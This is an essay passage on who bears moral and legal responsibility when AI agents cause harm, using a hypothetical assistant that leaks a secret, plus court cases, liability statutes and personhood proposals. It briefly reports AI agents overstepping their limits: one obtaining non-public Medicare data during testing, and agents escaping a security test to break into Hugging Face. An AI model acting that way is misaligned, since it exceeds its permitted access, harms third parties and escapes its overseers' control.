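Blame can also fall on the wrong person. In March 2018, one of Uber's automated test cars killed a woman who was crossing the road, after both the car and its back-up driver noticed her too late. A county prosecutor cleared the company of criminal liability, and Awad and colleagues note that the press focused on how distracted the driver had been. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the person nearest the machine absorbs the blame for a whole system, as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

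Stedtler and Leventi (2025), in *Who is responsible?*, argue that social prejudice influences which human gets the blame. They reviewed earlier studies rather than running their own. In one of these studies, men preferred apologetic voice assistants to sound female, and interrupted the assistants more often than women did. Other research found that people prefer a robot that blames itself for a mistake to one that blames the user or the team. A company can easily provide such a robot, and customers may then stop asking about the company's part in the mistake.

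Stedtler and Leventi also expect people to see helping as women's work, and so to blame a woman who doesn't help a robot in difficulty but praise a man who does. This is plausible, and some evidence suggests that how people behave towards robots affects how they treat each other soon afterwards. But the studies Stedtler and Leventi cite mostly measure how much people like or trust a robot. They don't show that bystanders would blame Ruth for her assistant's message more than they would blame a man who had thrown the same party.

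### Is there a gap?

None of this shows who *deserves* the blame. Andreas Matthias argued in "The responsibility gap" (2004) that sometimes no human does. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and know enough about how it will behave.
2. Nobody can fully predict or control what a learning machine will do.
3. So people are not responsible for everything a learning machine does.

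If the machine isn't responsible either, nobody is.

The second step is true of particular actions but much less true of *kinds* of action. Ruth could not have predicted the message about Tom, but she could easily have predicted that an assistant searching her mail would come across something private, and the company could have predicted that some of its assistants would repeat such things. A man who drives home drunk doesn't know whether he will hit anyone, but we still blame him if he does. Henrik Skaug Sætra similarly replies to Matthias that people who choose to use a system they neither understand nor control are responsible because they made that choice. Deborah Johnson adds that there will be a gap only if designers choose to leave one, and that designers should take responsibility for what they build.

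These replies deal well with carelessness but don't cover every case. Suppose the company had tested thoroughly for leaks, Ruth had given careful instructions, and the assistant still revealed Tom's illness because of a fault nobody had reason to expect. It would be unfair to blame anyone for taking a small risk that they had done all they reasonably could to reduce.

Daniel Tigard denies that even this is a special problem in "There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap" (2020). He thinks responsibility is a flexible practice with several forms, and that people can extend it to new technology as they have to other unfamiliar cases. Tigard seems right that harm without a culprit is nothing new. If a sound tree falls on a passer-by in a storm, there may be nobody to blame. But the assistant was doing a job for Ruth, and the company was earning money from it. Tom can reasonably expect something from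 Ruth and the company that he couldn't expect from the tree's owner, even if it isn't guilt.

In "Mind the Gap" (2022), Trystan Goetze argues that computing professionals must *take* responsibility for harm done by the systems they design, even though they may not be to blame for it. His argument rests on vicarious responsibility, where one person answers for what another has done. For example, parents often apologise to a neighbour when their child breaks a window, and we would think badly of them if they only pointed out that they hadn't thrown the ball. Vicarious responsibility fits the relationship between the company and its assistant quite well. It is harder to apply to individual employees, because thousands of people may have contributed to the model, and most of them had nothing to do with how it handles private letters.

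In "Robots, law and the retribution gap" (2016), John Danaher describes a different gap. He starts from evidence that people who suffer a serious harm want to find someone who deserves to suffer for it. As machines take over more work, they will be the most obvious cause of more harms. A machine can't deserve punishment, and the people who made it may have done nothing bad enough to deserve much. The desire for retribution will then have no proper target. Danaher fears that people will look for scapegoats or lose confidence in the law, but he also thinks the gap might give critics of retribution an opportunity.

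The survey by Lima and colleagues supports the psychological part of this argument, since participants wanted to punish machines that they didn't think they could usefully punish. But they gave their reactions soon after reading a short story. Steven Kraaijeveld thinks people can learn to control such feelings, and this kind of survey can't show whether they would. A desire for retribution can also go unsatisfied without anything being morally wrong, since it is good that nobody suffers for what happened to Tom if nobody deserves to.

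### Answering for the decision to delegate

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, say more exactly what someone like Ruth has to answer for. In their main example, the head of a research group lets an AI agent handle her correspondence. The agent deals with dozens of messages an hour, so it would be useless if she had to approve each one. But if she checks only its overall performance, she may miss something important. The agent might turn down one student's request for a meeting because the time is already taken, and another's because a journalist asked first. Each refusal makes sense on its own, but by the end of the week the agent has neglected the students she is supposed to supervise.

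She therefore has to do much of her supervising before the agent starts. Baum and colleagues think she should give it a "normative agenda" that sets out what it should try to achieve, what it may not do, which considerations should guide it when the rules don't cover a case, and when it must stop and ask. Afterwards she reads through what it did and revises the agenda. Much of the agenda comes from her existing roles. For example, a supervisor owes her students time even if she has never written this down.

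Ruth's agenda might have included instructions for the assistant to use the guests' letters only to plan the menu, to tell nobody why a guest needed a particular dish, and to ask her about anything medical. As Tom's friend, she already had a duty to protect his secret, so she should have thought of these instructions before giving the assistant her mail. If she gave none, she was careless and Tom can blame her in the ordinary way.

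Even if Ruth gave all of these instructions and checked the assistant's earlier work, it might still reveal the secret. Baum and colleagues say she would still owe Tom an answer. They call this "strict moral answerability" because it doesn't depend on fault, as the law calls an offence strict when the prosecution needn't prove a guilty state of mind. Tom can demand the answer because the instructions were supposed to protect him, and he keeps this right even if Ruth can't find out why the program failed. She might justify what she did, offer an excuse, or apologise. He may blame her only if she can neither justify nor excuse it.

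Shoemaker's account of answerability seems to exclude this. He holds that an agent is answerable for an outcome that reflects her judgement, and that she must have had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it. If Ruth's judgement was sound and she could not have foreseen the message, she has nothing to answer for. Maximilian Kiener, one of the paper's authors, replies that she had an earlier opportunity. She could take precautions against leaks in general, and taking them was a response to the reasons against this one.

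Kiener's reply explains why Tom may ask Ruth what precautions she took. It less clearly makes her answerable for the leak itself. Shoemaker could say that once she has shown her precautions were good, she has answered for everything that was really her doing. Even so, it matters in practice to Tom whether Ruth owes him a reply or can turn him away by saying she did nothing wrong.

The company may owe him one as well. If Ruth's instructions were sensible and the assistant couldn't follow them, Baum and colleagues hold the provider answerable. They add that responsibility is "not a pie", so Ruth and the company can each be fully answerable for the same harm. People seem to agree about human drivers. In the car experiments, a human driving alone who failed to avoid the pedestrian got 76 points, and two humans who shared the failure got 74 each. People seem to think differently about machines,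 since a machine got 76 when it drove alone but only 49 to 60 when it shared control with a human.

Strict answerability closes the responsibility gap in one sense by ensuring that somebody owes the victim an account. But it doesn't ensure that anyone is to blame, so Danaher's gap remains, and it doesn't settle who should pay. It is also demanding for ordinary users. Baum and colleagues admit that a person may not keep up with the reading and revising without help, and that written instructions and regular reviews can create an illusion of control. They cite a test of live agents that found eleven kinds of failure, including disclosing sensitive information. If an agent can't reliably follow an agenda, they say, people should not yet use it for high-risk work. Even planning a birthday party could be high-risk, because the assistant had access to everything that Ruth's friends had ever told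 her in confidence. It would be harsh to expect her to see this risk more clearly than the company that sold her the assistant.

Even if Ruth answers, Tom may not get what he needs. She can tell him why she trusted the assistant and what she told it to do, but not whether it disregarded him or failed to find his request. He might accept that she did nothing wrong and still suffer the "hermeneutic" harm of being unable to make sense of the message. According to *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents*, this harm can occur whether or not there is a responsibility gap.

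### OpenAI before an Australian inquiry

Baum and colleagues consider only individual people who supervise agents, not institutions. An institution, OpenAI, had to answer for one of its agents on 6 October 2026, when an Australian parliamentary committee questioned it in Sydney. During an evaluation in June, the agent had obtained non-public statistics from a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), OpenAI found out in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it wrote to a publicly available email address. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the incident public later that month. OpenAI says the agent did not see any personal health records.

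OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear and sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. Kwon began with an apology and said, "We should have handled our responsibilities better." The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable", as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports.

Kwon conceded that the breach should not have happened, but the delay in reporting it seems to have been harder to defend. He told the committee that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. When asked why nobody had gone straight to ministers, he said that staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical people to tell. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he called this "not good enough". He said the company should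 have told the people affected at once, even with incomplete information.

Nobody called the agent to give evidence. Its records could show what it had done, but the committee wanted to know why the company had allowed this to happen and then said nothing for weeks. KBC reported that the agent went "rogue", a word that could have made it a scapegoat. Kwon mostly talked about what OpenAI should have done, though he did call the breach accidental and suggest that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites. That is sensible advice, but awkward for a company to give to people it has just apologised to.

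The hearing fits Bovens's definition of accountability quite closely. OpenAI explained its conduct, the committee asked questions and passed judgement, and the company could still face consequences. But the committee depended heavily on OpenAI. Altman was able to stay away, and Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent its email.

OpenAI had already made some changes. According to KBC, it now monitors its models in real time during tests, and it had told the New South Wales government within 48 hours about another breach the week before. It was also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. Information Age reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents, and that it was using its own AI models to search the records for more. People were answering for the misconduct, even though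 AI models were helping to investigate it.

The Australian government set up a task force to investigate the breaches and began reviewing its own computer systems. It was also considering whether the agent's access to the Medicare portal had broken Australian law, and whether to make companies report such incidents, which Kwon said OpenAI would support.

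## What law can arrange without moral responsibility

A court can order a company to pay for harm its software caused without deciding whether the software is responsible for anything. A well-known example began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. A chatbot on the site wrote that passengers could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days, even if they had already travelled, but it linked to a page that said they could not claim it after travelling. Moffatt paid the full fare, applied for the discount within a week, and was still asking for the money in February.

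According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It didn't explain why, and it didn't claim that the chatbot was a person, though people often tell the story that way. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called the argument "remarkable" and said it in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. He replied that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

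The airline's argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been a person, because employers are generally legally responsible for what their staff tell customers at work.

Rivers treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it had carelessly given misleading information, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on that information and lost money as a result. Rivers could decide all of this without considering what the chatbot understood or intended. Moffatt had paid $1,630.36 for flights that should have cost $979.48, so Rivers awarded the difference of $650.88, plus $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees.

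California has since barred the airline's argument. Its *Civil Code section 1714.46* prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that the system caused the harm autonomously. Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense* notes that the rule took effect on 1 January 2026 and does not create strict liability. If Tom sued there, the company could still plead that it had tested the assistant carefully and that nobody could have foreseen this leak. If the court agreed, Tom might get nothing.

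English lawyers have reached a similar position without a new statute. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group supported by the Ministry of Justice, started from the premise that AI has no legal personality, as Mondaq's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Consults On Draft Legal Statement On Liability* explains. In its final statement, the taskforce concluded that judges can extend existing law to AI case by case, according to Mondaq's *AI Liability*.

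Daniel Gervais and John Nay explain how this is possible by separating status (whether something is a legal person) from attribution (who the law treats as having acted). Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* summarises their argument. Courts already attribute intentions to companies, which have no minds, and they could similarly attribute an AI agent's conduct to whoever built or deployed it. For Gervais and Nay, the AI is "the means of attribution, not its target". A court could then treat the assistant's message as a disclosure by Ruth or by the company, regardless of what went on inside the assistant.

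### Taking personhood apart

These rules all work only if there is somebody to sue. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* considers what to do when there is nobody. Its main example is an agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then harms someone. The paper proposes that the law should sometimes treat such an agent as a person, without first deciding whether it is conscious or rational.

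On this view, personhood is a bundle of obligations, both those the person owes to others (its responsibilities) and those others owe to it (its rights), and a community can assign them separately. The idea comes from work on property by Edella Schlager and Elinor Ostrom, who pointed out that someone can have the right to use a piece of land but not to sell it. A community could likewise make an agent liable for damage without giving it a vote. New Zealand did nearly the reverse in 2017, when it made the Whanganui River a legal person mainly so that people would have a duty to care for it.

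An entity with obligations also needs to be *addressable*, which means that others can identify it, communicate with it and make it bear the consequences of what it does. People have bodies and names, and companies have registered offices. The paper uses ships as its model for AI agents. A person harmed by a ship may be unable to reach its owner, who may live abroad or hide behind shell companies. Maritime law therefore allows a claim against the ship itself, and a court can arrest the ship and sell it if nobody pays.

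The comparison with ships is of limited help for ownerless agents. Arresting a ship works because the ship is valuable, can be in only one harbour at a time, and is usually something somebody wants back. An ownerless agent may be a copy of free software, and nobody may care whether a court switches it off. A victim could collect damages from such an agent only if it had money of its own.

The money might come from something like the Roman *peculium*, a separate fund that an owner could give his slave to do business with. If the business went badly, the owner was liable only up to the value of the fund. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* proposes a "digital peculium", which would require an agent to have registered capital or insurance before it could trade.

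These two precedents also show that legal standing is a poor guide to moral responsibility. The law classed the slave as property even though he could make a promise and understand what was wrong with breaking it. It also allows a ship, which understands nothing, to be a defendant.

### A fund that pays for harm

Suppose there are 10,000 party-planning assistants, each with a deposit of £500. In an average year, 20 of them reveal a secret, and each leak causes £4,000 of harm. If victims can claim only the deposit of the assistant that harmed them, they will receive a total of £10,000 for losses of £80,000, while £4.99 million stays unused in the other assistants' deposits. Raising every deposit to £4,000 would cover the losses, but the operators would have to set aside £40 million to do it.

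It is much cheaper to share the risk. If each victim first takes the £500 deposit, a common fund has to cover the other £3,500:

annual levy per assistant = (number of leaks × £3,500) / 10,000

With 20 leaks the levy is £7. Some years will have more leaks. A levy of £10.50 would pay for 30, and if leaks are independent of one another, the fund would fall short only about one year in seventy.

The leaks may well not be independent, because thousands of assistants can run on the same model. If a faulty update made one assistant in ten reveal a secret, there would be 1,000 victims, and the fund would need £3.5 million, or £350 from every operator. Someone with more money would have to guarantee the fund. The model's developer seems a better guarantor than an outside insurer, because the developer can test an update before releasing it.

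A flat levy also gives operators no reason to be careful, because they pay the same however many secrets their assistants reveal. The fund could charge more to operators with worse records, but some might still see the levy as the price of a leak, as the parents in Haifa may have seen the day-care fine.

### Starting again under another name

Deposits and records become less effective if an operator can replace a banned agent with a copy. Say an operator saves £100 a week by leaving out the privacy checks, and the authorities take eight weeks to notice. The operator gains £800 and loses a £500 deposit, for a profit of £300. It can then register a copy under a new name and make another £300. To stop this, the authorities must set the deposit above £800, catch offenders sooner, or limit what a new agent may do until it has its own record.

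*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* describes two ways to make it harder for a banned agent to start again. The first gives each agent a permanent, non-transferable identifier, tied to a human operator where there is one. If a court cancels the registration, everyone else must refuse to deal with the agent, much as medieval courts put outlaws outside the law's protection. The second makes an agent's identity depend on its relationships. A supervisor and an organisation must vouch for the agent, and they lose standing if it does harm, so a copy of a banned agent would have trouble finding anyone to vouch for it. This looks harder to evade, but the supervisor and organisation may be penalised for misconduct they couldn't have prevented.

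In both systems, the companies that supply the underlying models would check an agent's registration before serving it. The paper assumes these companies are few and easy to identify. That is true of the most expensive models, but anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, without going through a supplier.

A registrar can at least make it a rule that a copy inherits its original's record. This would settle how deposits and bans apply to the copy, but not which thing betrayed Tom.

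### Keeping the obligations on people

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they caused. The main danger is that people would use the robots to avoid liability themselves. Something similar happened in the 1980s, when a group of states used the International Tin Council to hold up the price of tin. The price collapsed, the Council could not pay its debts, and the English courts held that its creditors had no claim against the states that had set it up. A company could likewise deal with its customers through an electronic person that had very little money. In October 2020 the Parliament concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality.

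The same objection applies to the digital peculium, because the Roman version protected the owner by capping his losses. A deposit would help Tom only if he could also claim against the operator and the company for any loss it didn't cover.

Martin Hilbert, a professor of communication, would trace every harm to human choices. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI* reports on the framework he published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. It has five layers, which are easy to find in Ruth's case:

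- *Objective.* The developers chose what to reward, perhaps prompt replies from guests.
- *Training.* They chose the data and feedback that shaped how the assistant treats private letters.
- *Deployment.* The company let the assistant search a whole mailbox.
- *Use.* Ruth chose what to tell it.
- *Care afterwards.* The company either followed up earlier complaints about leaks or ignored them.

At each layer, a court would ask whose decision it was, whether the decision caused a foreseeable harm, and how to divide the responsibility. Nobody would be liable just for being part of the chain. When a foreseeable harm occurs, Hilbert would also let courts presume that the company was careless unless it can show otherwise. This would help Tom considerably, since the company has the test results and he doesn't. For harms that nobody can divide among those who caused them, Hilbert points to Superfund,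 the American law on toxic waste, under which one polluter may have to pay for a whole clean-up.

The framework works well for Ruth's party but less well for the agent that outlives its owner. Somebody chose to release that agent, so there is a human choice to examine, but a victim can't collect much from someone who has died or can't be identified.

Three researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, have this problem in mind when they compare AI systems to dogs. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes the comparison, which draws on medieval English law about animals and sorts systems by how dangerous they are and whether anybody answers for them:

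| | Somebody answers for it | Nobody clearly does |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Pomeranian: a city's chatbot for small businesses | Fox: a free model that thousands of people have modified |
| High risk | Pit bull: a system that ranks emergency patients | Wolf: agents that earn money and create more agents |

Under the dog comparison, owners of "Pomeranian" and "pit bull" agents would pay for the harm their agents did. Agents would carry digital "dog tags" identifying their owners and permissions, and regulators would keep "wolf" agents away from anything dangerous. But Weinstock suggests that an agent nobody can trace to a person might itself be liable, as a corporation is, perhaps with an insurance pool funded by the industry.

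The magazine's example of a wolf is doubtful. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were dangerous, but everybody soon knew whose they were, so in the comparison they were escaped pit bulls rather than wolves. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November over this and other alleged attacks, claiming that it had tested powerful models without adequate safeguards.

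Blycha and colleagues want to prevent agents from losing their owners. At present, they argue, technical systems can show that an agent had permission to enter a database, but not who is legally responsible for what it did there. They propose a public register in which every AI system is a legal *object* attached to at least one identified person or company. Before an agent acted, software would check the action against machine-readable versions of the contracts and laws that applied. The responsible person could withdraw the agent's authority at once, and businesses would admit only registered agents.

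Like *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, this proposal depends on registration and would exclude unregistered agents. The two differ mainly on an agent with nobody behind it. Blycha and colleagues would exclude it, while *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* might make it a defendant. Excluding it is surely better where possible. If it gets in anyway and hurts someone, a common fund can pay the victim and a court can order the agent's removal without anyone calling it a person.

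Personhood might still help with deterrence. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that AIs with property would have something to lose, though the threat of losing it would deter them only if they cared about keeping it.

### Legislatures that have refused

Several American states have ruled out AI personhood in advance. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) examines the first bans, which Idaho passed in 2022 and Utah in 2024. Idaho's ban also covers animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". Its sponsor warned her colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. The sponsor of Utah's law said it identified personhood with human beings, though the law left companies as legal persons.

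By June 2026 at least nine states had enacted or introduced laws of this kind, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), and Oklahoma's House of Representatives had passed a bill by 94 votes to 2. The exact number of bans is uncertain. The Regulatory Review counts North Dakota's 2023 law, but Liebman points out that legislators removed the prohibition before passing the law and kept only a general definition of "person". The Regulatory Review also lists Tennessee's bill as pending, whereas AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor had signed it.

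How much these bans forbid is unclear. Under what Liebman calls the orthodox theory, anything with legal rights or duties is a legal person, so Idaho could not make an agent liable for damages, even if they were paid from the agent's own deposit. Under the rival bundle theory, a legal person must have a cluster of such rights and duties, so a single liability might not be enough to make an agent a person. Under either theory, a state with a ban could still require registration, insurance and a common fund, because none of these requires treating the agent as more than an object.

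Some bills also try to settle whether AI is sentient. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient, and a bill in the Missouri House of Representatives would do so "for all purposes under state law". Legislators can decide who may sue and own property, because those rights depend on the law, but they can't decide by vote whether something has feelings. The Regulatory Review objects that such laws close the question permanently, but a later legislature could repeal them if the evidence changed.

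### What compensation leaves out

If the fund sends Tom his £4,000, he may still want somebody to acknowledge that he was wronged, tell him why it happened and be sorry for it.

Moffatt got some acknowledgement. In February 2023, an employee of the airline admitted that the chatbot's words had been "misleading", and the airline offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept. The airline then spent another year denying that it owed anything. Rivers's ruling publicly established that the airline had been careless. That is worth something to a person who has spent months saying so, though the acknowledgement came from the tribunal and not from the airline.

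A no-fault fund would give Tom less than that. Hilbert mentions the American scheme for vaccine injuries as one model for AI. The Brighter Side of News notes that this scheme can settle a claim without anybody finding that the vaccine caused the injury. Tom could get his money within weeks, because nobody would have to prove or admit that the company or Ruth had done anything wrong. A lawsuit might take years and fail, but it would at least put the question of wrongdoing to somebody with the authority to answer it.

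Courts can also order companies to hand over records, which sometimes helps a victim discover reasons, but a victim can often win without them. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of system its chatbot was, and Moffatt won without learning why it had given the wrong advice. Rivers had to know only that the advice was wrong and that the airline had taken too little care to prevent it.

Remorse is harder for the law to produce. Hart thought legal pressure typically consists of threats, and a threat can make people apologize without making them regret what they did. Japan's Supreme Court held in 1956 that courts could order people to publish apologies for defamation. South Korea's Constitutional Court rejected such orders in 1991 because they forced people to profess guilt they might not feel. The law can even discourage a good apology. In California, lawyers can't use an expression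 of sympathy after an accident as evidence of liability, but they can use an admission of fault. A company that takes legal advice therefore has a reason to say it is sorry about what happened without admitting blame.

The remorse can't come from the fund, because most of Tom's money would come from the operators of the other 9,999 assistants, who did nothing to him.
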